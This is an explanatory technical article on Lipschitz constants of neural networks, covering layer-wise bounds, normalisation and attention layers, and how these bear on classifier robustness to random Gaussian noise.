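# Lipschitz constraints and the robustness of neural networks to input noise

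## Classifiers, input noise and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is a limit on how sensitive it is to changes in its input. It is the smallest number L such that changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he first wrote down a condition of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. A neural network is also a function, one that might turn an image into a list of numbers. Since 2013, researchers have used the Lipschitz constant of networks to explain why tiny disturbances of the input can change the result, and to build networks that resist them. Most of this work concerns disturbances designed to cause an error. Whether a small constant also protects a network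 against random disturbances, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, is a separate question, and the usual argument that it does has several steps.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For example, a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, is a vector of 3,072 numbers. Lecture slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, work through a smaller case, an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the possible labels cat, dog and ship. For each label, the classifier has four weights, one per pixel, and an extra number called the bias. It calculates the label's score by multiplying each pixel value by its weight, summing the products and adding the bias. The dog weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and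 0 and the dog bias is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which omits the ship bias of −1.2). The classifier returns the label with the highest score, here dog.

A feed-forward neural network performs several such calculations in sequence. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, on artint.info, writes the network as f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))), where each fᵢ is a layer. A layer takes a vector, forms weighted sums with biases, and passes each sum through an activation function. The usual choice for every layer but the last is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network needs a nonlinear activation because a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so the extra layers would otherwise add nothing. The last layer produces the scores.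 Softmax often converts them into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the label doesn't change.

The chapter's example uses MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and ten outputs, one score per digit. It was trained on five passes through the 60,000 training images. Its *clean error*, the share of undisturbed inputs it mislabels, was 3.0% on the 10,000 test images.

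### Distance, slope and the constant

"How far" an input moves needs a measure, and the usual one is Euclidean distance: take the difference in each coordinate, square it, sum the squares, and take the square root. If all four pixels of the small image change by 1, the image moves a distance of √4 = 2. With ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between two inputs, and the same notation for outputs, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

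‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair x and x′. A function with L at most 1 is "1-Lipschitz": it never pushes two points further apart than they were.

For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. The line 3x + 1 has L = 3. ReLU has slope 0 on one side of zero and slope 1 on the other, so its constant is 1, as listed in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). The parabola x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because it gets steeper without limit. A curve with slope ½ everywhere except on one short stretch, where the slope is 4, has L = 4 however short the stretch is. L therefore doesn't show how much of the input space is that steep.

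With several inputs, how fast the output changes depends on the direction of the change as well as the starting point. The dog score above has the same weights for every image, so its Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, √(1.5² + 1.3² + 2.1² + 0²) ≈ 2.89. Moving an image one unit in the direction (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0) raises the dog score by about 2.89, while changing only the fourth pixel, by any amount, leaves the score the same.

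A classifier's Lipschitz constant applies to its scores rather than its labels, because a label jumps from "dog" to "ship" at some boundary, and a function with jumps has no finite L. Brau and colleagues make this point and add that the scores of every feed-forward network built from standard layers do have a finite constant (attention layers, the main component of language models, are the exception). Since a finite constant is so common, it is useful only when it is small and known.

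### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Gaussian noise of level σ adds an independent random number to each coordinate of the input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About 68% of these numbers lie between −σ and σ, and about 95% between −2σ and 2σ. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note that this noise can appear in low light. Their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set a standard test for image classifiers.

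A value of σ is meaningful only relative to the units of the input. Noise of level 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 is equivalent to noise of level 25.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 255. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) multiply σ by the standard deviation of each numeric feature, so a widely spread feature receives more noise than a narrow one. Two experiments at σ = 0.5 may therefore have disturbed their inputs by very different amounts. The overall length of the noise vector also grows with the number of coordinates, so noise that is slight in each pixel of a large image moves the image far in Euclidean distance.

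An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen because it alters the label. Brau and colleagues observe that such changes are easy to compute, but that a random disturbance rarely alters the label unless it is large. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to common corruptions as the classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions it is likely to encounter, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small size limit.

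One network can be more robust than another to adversarial perturbations but less robust to random noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. Adversarial training might protect 80% of the scans against every small perturbation but leave the other 20% easily misclassified under ordinary noise. They argue that a hospital would be better off with a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if far fewer of its scans are safe against an adversary.

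### Two ways to count failures

Suppose a network labels a clean image x, then labels it again with noise ε added. If the second label differs from the first, the noise has caused a *label flip*. If the second label differs from the true class of x, the network has made an error under noise, and the *noise error* is the share of noisy test inputs on which this happens. Wang and colleagues call these events "prediction change" and "corrupted instance". They also mention comparing the second label with the true class of the noisy image itself, which would matter if the noise were so heavy that an image of a 7 no longer showed a 7. Noisy images usually have no labels of their own, so noise error is calculated on the assumption that the noise doesn't change the true class.

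The following counts, invented for illustration, are for two networks on the same 100 test images, with one draw of noise per image.

| Images out of 100 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the clean image | 10 | 20 |
| Right when clean, wrong under noise | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong when clean, right under noise | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong when clean, a different wrong label under noise | 2 | 0 |
| **Label flips** | **17** | **6** |
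| **Wrong under noise** | **19** | **24** |

Network B has about a third as many flips as the other network but makes more mistakes on noisy images. Noise error equals clean error, plus the share of images that noise turns from right to wrong, minus the share that it turns from wrong to right. A method that reduces flips therefore lowers the noise error only if it does not raise the clean error by as much or more. A network that gives every image the same label never flips, which is why Wang and colleagues reject prediction change as a measure of a network's overall robustness. Guarantees have the same limitation, as Brau and colleagues point out, because a label can be wrong even if a proof shows that no small perturbation can change it.

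The gap between these measures also appears in real networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the later ResNet-50. On clean images, AlexNet's error was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 made 80% as many errors as AlexNet. Across all fifteen types of corruption in the benchmark, the *extra* error that corruption caused had hardly changed between the AlexNet and ResNet generations. Error on corrupted images alone would therefore overstate the newer designs' gain in robustness, because their lower error there came from better accuracy on clean images.

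### Where the idea came from

The link between Lipschitz constants and fragile networks dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that image classifiers with good test accuracy would mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled networks with different layers or networks trained on different images. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, motivated by computer security, had independently shown much the same weakness in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013.

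Szegedy and colleagues also offered a partial explanation. They calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of the network could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were large. If each layer can amplify a change several times over, a change too small to see in the input might be large by the time it reaches the scores. The obvious remedy was to keep the layers' bounds small.

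The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, objected that the calculation gave only an upper bound and that a Lipschitz constant is a global property. The objection has force. Like the curve that is steep on one short stretch, a network can have a large constant and still change little around nearly every image it will ever receive. A large bound therefore leaves large amplification possible but doesn't explain why it happens at ordinary photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered a rival account within the year. It traced the weakness to the networks' being too linear, so that many small changes, each in the direction of its weight, add up to a large change in a score. Neither argument counts against the remedy of keeping the bound small, which still limits how far a change in the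 input can move the scores.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), which classifies the competing definitions, places the paper that reported the original finding among those that compare the label of the altered image with the label of the unaltered one. That paper therefore measured flips, or changes in the network's label. If the network labels an image correctly at first, and the altered image still looks the same to a person, a flip is also an error. Over a whole test set, flips and errors differ because the network also mislabels some unaltered images.

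### The inference in five steps

Extended from chosen perturbations to random ones, the argument for bounding a network's layers goes like this:

1. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant no larger than some known number.
2. So the whole network has a Lipschitz constant no larger than a known number, namely the product of the layers' bounds.
3. So noise in the input moves the scores only a little.
4. So the highest score stays the highest, provided it had enough of a lead, and the label does not change.
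5. So the network makes fewer errors under Gaussian noise than it would have made without the bounds.

The early steps are widely accepted in current research. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) observes that trained networks can have large Lipschitz constants and amplify small perturbations. It describes a "simple and direct" remedy, which is to keep the spectral norm of each weight matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) at or below one, making the whole network 1-Lipschitz. Levene and Harris also mention Lipschitz continuity as a theoretical way to limit how far noise shifts the output. However, they see drawbacks in what such networks can express and how much computation is needed, and they prefer to measure the effect of noise directly.

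Each of the five steps needs its own conditions. In the first, bounding the weights does not necessarily bound the layer. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its size across a batch of inputs. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that, with batch normalisation, a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even when every weight matrix has a spectral norm of exactly one.

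## How each layer's constant bounds the whole network

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the network's constant only if it covers every layer, including batch normalisation. These constants are easy to find in a plain ReLU network, but normalisation and attention layers take more care.

### The composition rule

Suppose a network has two layers, f₁ with constant L₁ and then f₂ with constant L₂. Move the input from x to x′. The output of f₁ moves by at most L₁ · ‖x − x′‖. This movement is the change in the input to f₂, whose output moves at most L₂ times as far:

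‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f₁(x) − f₁(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

The two layers together therefore have a constant of at most L₁L₂. Each further layer multiplies by its own constant, so for n layers

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and this product is called the *layer-wise bound*. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) takes the rule from a 1969 work by the mathematician Herbert Federer, so it is much older than its use on neural networks.

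With three layers whose constants are 2, 3 and 0.5, an input shift of 0.01 becomes at most 0.02 after the first layer, 0.06 after the second and 0.03 at the output. A contracting layer can therefore offset an expanding one. Even small departures from 1 compound with depth. Ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten with 1.1 give about 2.6 and ten with 0.9 give about 0.35. The network's true constant can be far below the product of its layers' constants, because the change one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

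### Linear layers and convolutions

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b the vector of biases. For two inputs,

(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′).

The bias shifts every output by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the distance between outputs. The layer's constant is therefore the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The matrix's singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. For a diagonal matrix, it is the largest absolute value on the diagonal.

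Software usually estimates the spectral norm by power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until the vector settles on the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early returns a number that is slightly too small and not strictly an upper bound.

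A convolution, the standard layer for images, slides a small set of weights called a kernel across its input and takes a weighted sum at every position. The layer is therefore linear, and its matrix repeats the kernel in every row, shifted one position each time. For the kernel (1, 1) and a signal of three numbers, the matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Its spectral norm is √3 ≈ 1.73, whereas the kernel's length as a vector is √2 ≈ 1.41. The kernel's length underestimates the layer's constant because the middle number enters both sums. The norm rises towards 2 as the signal gets longer. Luo and colleagues therefore give a convolutional layer's constant as the spectral norm of the full linear operator.

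### Why ReLU contributes a factor of 1

Take two numbers a and b, with a the larger. There are three cases.

- If neither is negative, ReLU leaves both alone and the distance stays a − b.
- If both are negative, ReLU turns both into 0 and the distance becomes 0.
- If a is at least 0 and b is negative, ReLU keeps a and replaces b with 0. The distance becomes a, which is less than a − b because −b is positive.

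In every case |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|. For vectors u and v, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the same inequality holds coordinate by coordinate. Squaring and adding gives

Σ (ReLU(uᵢ) − ReLU(vᵢ))² ≤ Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²,

and taking square roots gives ‖ReLU(u) − ReLU(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. When all the coordinates are positive the two sides are equal, so no number below 1 would do.

A function with Lipschitz constant 1 never increases the distance between two points, but it can reduce it. ReLU has constant 1 and maps (−4, 3) and (−1, 3), which are 3 apart, to the same point, (0, 3). It leaves (2, 3) and (5, 3) unchanged, so they stay 3 apart. A rotation also has constant 1, but it preserves every distance.

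Each ReLU contributes a factor of 1 to the layer-wise bound, so the bound for a ReLU network is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. The calculation does not include any shrinking that ReLU does at a particular input.

### Other activations, pooling and residual blocks

The values for activations below come from the survey by Luo and colleagues.

| Component | Lipschitz constant | Where it comes from |
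|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | slope for positive inputs |
| Leaky ReLU (slope α below zero, 0 < α < 1) | 1 | slope for positive inputs |
| tanh | 1 | slope at zero |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | slope at zero |
| GELU | about 1.13 | slope near 1.41 |
| Softmax | 1/2 | acts on the whole vector |
| Max-pooling, separate windows | 1 | see below |
| Residual block x + φ(x) | at most 1 + the constant of φ | sum of two paths |

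Earlier papers listed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for both sigmoid and softmax. This upper bound is valid but loose. Over ten sigmoid layers, it inflates the product by a factor of 4¹⁰, or more than a million.

GELU, common in language models, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It resembles a smoothed ReLU, but its slope rises above 1 as it approaches the line y = x from below. Over twelve layers, this multiplies the network's bound by about 4.3. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) remove this factor by dividing GELU by its largest slope, 1.1289. The model they started from used the square of ReLU, which has no Lipschitz constant because its slope, like a parabola's, grows without limit.

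Max-pooling splits a layer's output into windows and keeps the largest number in each. The largest number in a window cannot change by more than the biggest change to any number in that window, so the Euclidean constant is 1 when the windows don't overlap. If they overlap, one number can be the largest in several windows. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, a pixel can belong to four windows. Raising that pixel by 1 can raise four outputs by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √4 = 2, so the constant is 2.

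A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch φ. A change in the input passes through unchanged, and the branch adds at most Lip(φ) times that change, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(φ). Newhouse and colleagues point out that the block doubles its input when φ returns that input unchanged. Ten such blocks in sequence have a constant of 1,024, even though no layer in them has a constant above 1. Luo and colleagues extend the calculation to networks with arbitrary branches by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. Two residual blocks in sequence with branch constants a and b have four paths, which give a bound of 1 + a + b + ab, or (1 + a)(1 + b).

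The residual rule adds the constants of the two paths, so it ignores any cancellation between them. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, rely on this cancellation in the block x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ no larger than 2/‖W‖². The rule allows this block a constant of up to 3, but the block is 1-Lipschitz. With one variable, for example, its slope is 1 where ReLU outputs zero and 1 − τw² elsewhere. Since τw² is at most 2, the slope always lies between −1 and 1.

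### A two-layer network worked in full

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two scores:

- W₁ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), with no bias.
- ReLU acts on the two results.
- W₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with biases −0.1 and 0.1.

The spectral norm of W₁ is 2, its largest diagonal entry. W₂ᵀW₂ is diagonal with both diagonal entries equal to 2, so both singular values of W₂ are √2 and W₂ stretches every vector by exactly that factor. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 2 × 1 × √2 ≈ 2.83. An input shift of 0.1, in any direction and from any starting point, moves the pair of scores by at most 0.283.

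| Input | After ReLU | Scores | Distance from the scores for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (2.4, 1.6) | 0 |
| (1.1, 1) | (2.2, 0.5) | (2.6, 1.8) | 0.283 |
| (1, 1.1) | (2, 0.55) | (2.45, 1.55) | 0.071 |

Moving the first input by 0.1 can change the scores by the full amount the bound allows, so here the bound equals the network's true Lipschitz constant. The same shift in the second input moves the scores a quarter as far. When the first input is negative, its hidden unit is off, so moving from (−1, 1) to (−0.9, 1) leaves the scores at (0.4, −0.4).

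The bound depends on only one number from each matrix. Replacing the 0.5 in W₁ with 1.9 would make the network almost four times as sensitive to its second input but leave the bound at 2.83. Changing the biases would change the scores, and perhaps the label, but not the bound.

### Measuring by the largest coordinate

Another common way to measure a change is by its largest coordinate, so that the distance between (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.95) is 0.1. The composition rule still holds and ReLU still has constant 1, but linear layers need a different norm. As Kim and colleagues set out, a matrix's constant is then its largest absolute row sum, found by adding the absolute values in each row and taking the largest total. This is the most that any output can change when each input changes by at most 1.

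In the worked network, the row sums of W₁ are 2 and 0.5, and those of W₂ are both 2. The bound is 2 × 2 = 4, so if neither input changes by more than 0.1, neither score changes by more than 0.4. This time the bound is not exact. While both hidden units are on, the scores depend on the inputs through the rows (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), whose absolute sums are 2.5, so the true limit on the change in each score is 0.25.

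The 4 and the 2.83 are based on different distances, and neither result is stronger in general. A change of 0.1 in every value of a 3,072-number image has size 0.1 by the largest coordinate but 5.5 in Euclidean distance. The choice of distance also affects the constants. A unit with 512 inputs, each with weight 0.01, has a Euclidean constant of 0.23 but a largest-coordinate constant of 5.12, because 512 small changes can all push its output the same way. A published Lipschitz bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses.

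### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation behaves differently during and after training. In training it subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by the feature's standard deviation over that batch. Afterwards it normally uses stored averages μ and v of the mean and variance, together with a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ · (input − μ) / √(v + ε) + β,

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. With the stored values fixed, this is a linear layer with a diagonal matrix and a bias, and its constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(v + ε) among the features. It can be large. A feature with a stored variance of 0.0001 and γ = 1 gives a factor of about 95 when ε is 0.00001. The composition rule still works, but someone who limits the spectral norms of the weights to 1 and omits this factor has not bounded the network.

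Layer normalisation, used in most transformers, calculates the mean and standard deviation from each vector's own coordinates rather than using stored values. The divisor therefore depends on the input, and the layer is not linear even after training. For example, the vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) both have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001. Without ε, the layer turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are a thousand times further apart. For vectors ten times smaller, the factor would be 10,000, and it grows without limit as the variance goes to zero.

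Papers seem to disagree about whether layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues warn that its gain diverges as the variance approaches zero, but *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) counts it among the Lipschitz components of a transformer. The difference is largely due to ε, a small constant added to the variance. When ε is inside the square root, the divisor is at least √ε, so the factor is at most 1/√ε (times the learned scale). *ROAD* (2026) uses the same lower limit to bound a transformer component containing RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The resulting bound may still be too large to be useful. For ε = 0.00001 it is about 316, and multiplying the bounds of 24 such layers in a row gives about 10⁶⁰. Newhouse and colleagues note that the official code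 for LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, sets ε to zero in one of its normalisation steps, which removes the lower limit on the divisor.

### Exponential growth under batch normalisation

Soleymani and colleagues (November 2026) analyse batch normalisation in its training form. Their network takes a whole batch as input, written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, and they measure the distance between two batches as the Euclidean distance over all entries. Their main theorem concerns a simplified network with no activation function or mean subtraction, and with as many examples as features. Each layer multiplies the batch by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all distances, and then divides every column by its length. They prove that, for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal matrices gives a network whose Lipschitz constant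 is at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and independent of m (γ here is a growth rate, not the learned scale).

A batch of two examples with two features shows where the amplification comes from. Suppose the two feature columns both have length 1 and point in almost the same direction, with a dot product of 0.9999. A rotation by 45° replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The difference column has length 0.01, and normalisation stretches it to length 1. The layer has therefore amplified the small difference between the columns a hundredfold, although the rotation's spectral norm is exactly 1.

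The proof compares such a batch with a neighbour that lacks the small component, which makes the neighbour a "rank-deficient" matrix. Rotating and rescaling cannot create a missing direction, so the neighbour stays rank-deficient through every layer, while the small component in the original batch grows until it is comparable with the others. The two batches start exponentially close together and finish a fixed distance apart, so the ratio of the final distance to the initial one is exponentially large. The result also holds for normalisation that subtracts the mean, and for ReLU networks in which a fixed shift of 2 keeps every input to ReLU positive, so ReLU leaves the inputs unchanged. When a linear readout is added, the tiny difference between the batches can reverse the classifier's decision.

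This is consistent with the composition rule. The orthogonal matrix has constant 1, but the product would also be enormous if it included the division that follows. The theorem matters less for a deployed classifier than its wording may suggest, because such a classifier usually applies stored averages and labels each image independently of the others. Its normalisation layers are then the fixed linear maps described above, and the product of their constants is finite.

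The growth also depends on the choice of inputs. In an experiment with two features, each layer's rotation was chosen by searching over angles, and the distance between pairs of inputs was measured as they passed through the network. For the constructed pair, the amplification rose exponentially with depth. For pairs that differed by a random Gaussian perturbation, it stayed nearly flat at both the median and the 95th percentile, which suggests that random noise almost never pointed in the direction used in the proof.

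The authors nevertheless expected trained networks to be sensitive to Gaussian noise, because natural images are close to low-rank and independent noise in every pixel makes them full-rank. They tested a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format as MNIST). Besides pixel noise, they tried one random offset per row, one per column, and noise that altered only the image's singular values, which keeps the image within its existing directions. They gave all four kinds of noise the same overall size. On the 28 × 28 images, for example, they scaled each perturbation to a length of 28σ before clipping the pixels to the valid range. Noise in the singular values reduced accuracy, confidence and the winning score's lead much less than the other three kinds did.

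They also trained matching networks without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate under very slight noise but lost accuracy abruptly once the noise passed a moderate level, while those without it declined more gradually. This is direct evidence that batch normalisation can worsen errors under strong Gaussian noise, at least in small networks.

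The experiments are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, where each row is an example, whereas the experiments change the rank of a single image, where each row is a row of pixels. The loss of accuracy also doesn't track the increase in rank. In the paper's measurements, row and column offsets often left an image's rank about the same or even lowered it, yet they harmed accuracy far more than noise in the singular values did. And if the networks used stored averages, as is usual in testing, each image passed through fixed scales and the theorem's amplification played no part.

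### Self-attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, represent their input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, each standing for a piece of text or a patch of an image. A self-attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. To set the weights, the layer usually applies further linear maps, takes the dot product of the token with every token in the sequence, and passes the results through softmax, which gives more weight to tokens with larger dot products.

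Kim and colleagues prove that a dot-product self-attention layer has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a simple case of their argument, tokens are single numbers, all the linear maps are 1, and the sequence is 0, R and −R. The dot products of the token 0 with all three tokens are zero, so softmax gives each a weight of 1/3 and the output for that token is 0. If the token rises slightly above zero, its dot product with R becomes positive and its dot product with −R negative, so weight shifts from −R to R. A larger R makes the weight shift faster and makes each shift change the output more. The slope of the output at zero is 1/3 plus the variance of the tokens, or 1/3 + 2R²/3. This is about 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it keeps growing with R, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

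If the size of the tokens is limited, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the limit. *How Smooth Is Attention?*, by Castin, Ablin and Peyré, shows that on any bounded region this constant grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length, so quadrupling the number of tokens at most roughly doubles the bound. The size of the region matters more. In the explicit formula that Luo and colleagues quote from this work, the leading term contains the square of the radius, so doubling the radius quadruples that term.

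Kim and colleagues replaced the layer with "L2 attention", which sets the weights by the squared distance between tokens instead of the dot product and uses the same linear map for both tokens in each comparison. It has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, with a Euclidean bound that grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. Another approach keeps standard attention and analyzes its sensitivity only near a given input. Havens, Araujo and colleagues used this approach in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* to obtain non-trivial robustness guarantees for vision transformers, despite the lack of a global constant.

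### Transformers with a bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers in which every component has a known Lipschitz constant. They removed layer normalisation, made the attention weights less sensitive to the dot products, and constrained the weight matrices after each training step. Their residual block computes a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·φ(x), instead of x + φ(x), where N is the number of layers. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average, and adding layers no longer increases the bound.

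A small model trained on Shakespeare's text had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and reached 60% validation accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though the authors caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. With a bound of 10, a 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the authors had to let the weights grow until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴, and they trained on four times as much text.

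The composition rule produces bounds this large. If each φ has constant K, the averaged block multiplies the bound by 1 + (K − 1)/N. With N = 12 layers and K = 1,000, that is a factor of about 84 per layer, or more than 10²³ in total. The model was far more stable than a bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees. Its largest activation over a test batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. These bounds measure distance by the root mean square of a token's coordinates, taking the largest value over all tokens, so they are not directly comparable with Euclidean bounds.

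Furuya and colleagues (2026) study what a transformer loses in principle when its Lipschitz constant is small. Their attention layer has the same form as their ReLU block and outputs the token minus a small multiple of a weighted average. If the tokens come from a bounded region and the multiple is small enough, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the token it is updating, with the other tokens held fixed. They prove that transformers made of these layers can approximate any function with the corresponding Lipschitz properties as closely as desired, with guarantees that do not depend on the number of tokens. The proof does not show how well such networks train. The bound of 1 also does not cover noise in an image, which disturbs every patch at once. For changes in the other tokens, they prove only that some finite constant exists, which depends on the region and the depth.

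In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) build an image classifier from a vision transformer that shifts features between neighbouring positions instead of using attention. They report that large inputs and high-dimensional attention make tight bounds hard to obtain, and that training for a large classification margin under a Lipschitz bound heavily restricts the weights. According to Brau and colleagues, as of October 2026 no transformer had guaranteed robustness to perturbations as large as those covered by guarantees for convolutional networks.

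## How far the layer-wise bound overstates the true constant

In the two-layer network above, the layer-wise bound of 2.83 was also the true Lipschitz constant, partly because the second matrix happened to stretch every direction equally. In most networks the bound is too large, usually by a factor that grows with depth.

### Weight matrices with masks between them

At nearly every input, a small enough change leaves each ReLU unit on the side of zero where it already was. Near that input the network is linear, and its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input) is

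J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

Each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix, or mask, with a 1 for every unit of layer i that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. The biases don't appear in the formula, but they help determine which units are on. The spectral norm of J(x) is the local slope at x, and the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest local slope over all inputs.

A mask never lengthens a vector, so ‖J(x)‖ is at most ‖Wₙ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖, which is the layer-wise bound. The two are equal only if every matrix in turn stretches the same input change by the maximum amount. After W₁ stretches it, the change must pass through D₁ without losing length and point in the direction that W₂ stretches most, and so on to the last layer. Suppose W₁ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, and W₂ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2. Both have spectral norm 2, so the bound is 4. But W₂W₁ is the identity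 matrix, and with ReLU between the two layers the network's constant is 1.

### The absolute value as a network

Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

W₁ is the column (1, −1) and W₂ is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the layer-wise bound is 2. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the true constant is 1.

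The masks show why the layer-wise bound is twice the true constant. Raising a positive x by 1 changes the inputs of the two hidden units by (1, −1), which has length √2. The second unit is off, so the outputs change by (1, 0), which has length 1. The ReLU therefore removes one factor of √2. The other is lost to misalignment, because W₂ stretches vectors along (1, 1) by √2 but stretches (1, 0) only by 1.

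Ten copies of this network in sequence still compute |x|, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing, but their layer-wise bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Merging the adjacent linear layers of neighbouring copies doesn't lower this bound, since each merged matrix has spectral norm 2.

No ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can compute |x| exactly, but such networks can approximate it as closely as desired. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proves this for every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, and a computer has checked the proof. The construction carries the input to the output in J small rotations, each of which shrinks the result by a factor of cos(π/2J). The total factor is about 0.88 for ten rotations and 0.99 for a hundred. Each rotation takes many layers, and the theorem puts no limit on the depth.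 So the excess in the bound for |x| comes from the particular weights, and a much deeper network with a bound of 1 can compute nearly the same function.

### Same function, different bound

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, list several ways weights can inflate the bound. The simplest is a dead unit. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then y is never negative, so z is always 0. The true constant is therefore 0, but the layer-wise bound is a million.

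The true constant also depends on the biases, which the layer-wise bound ignores. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) has a layer-wise bound of 2 for every b. With b = 1, it rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its true constant is 1. With b = 0, the two terms cancel and the constant is 0.

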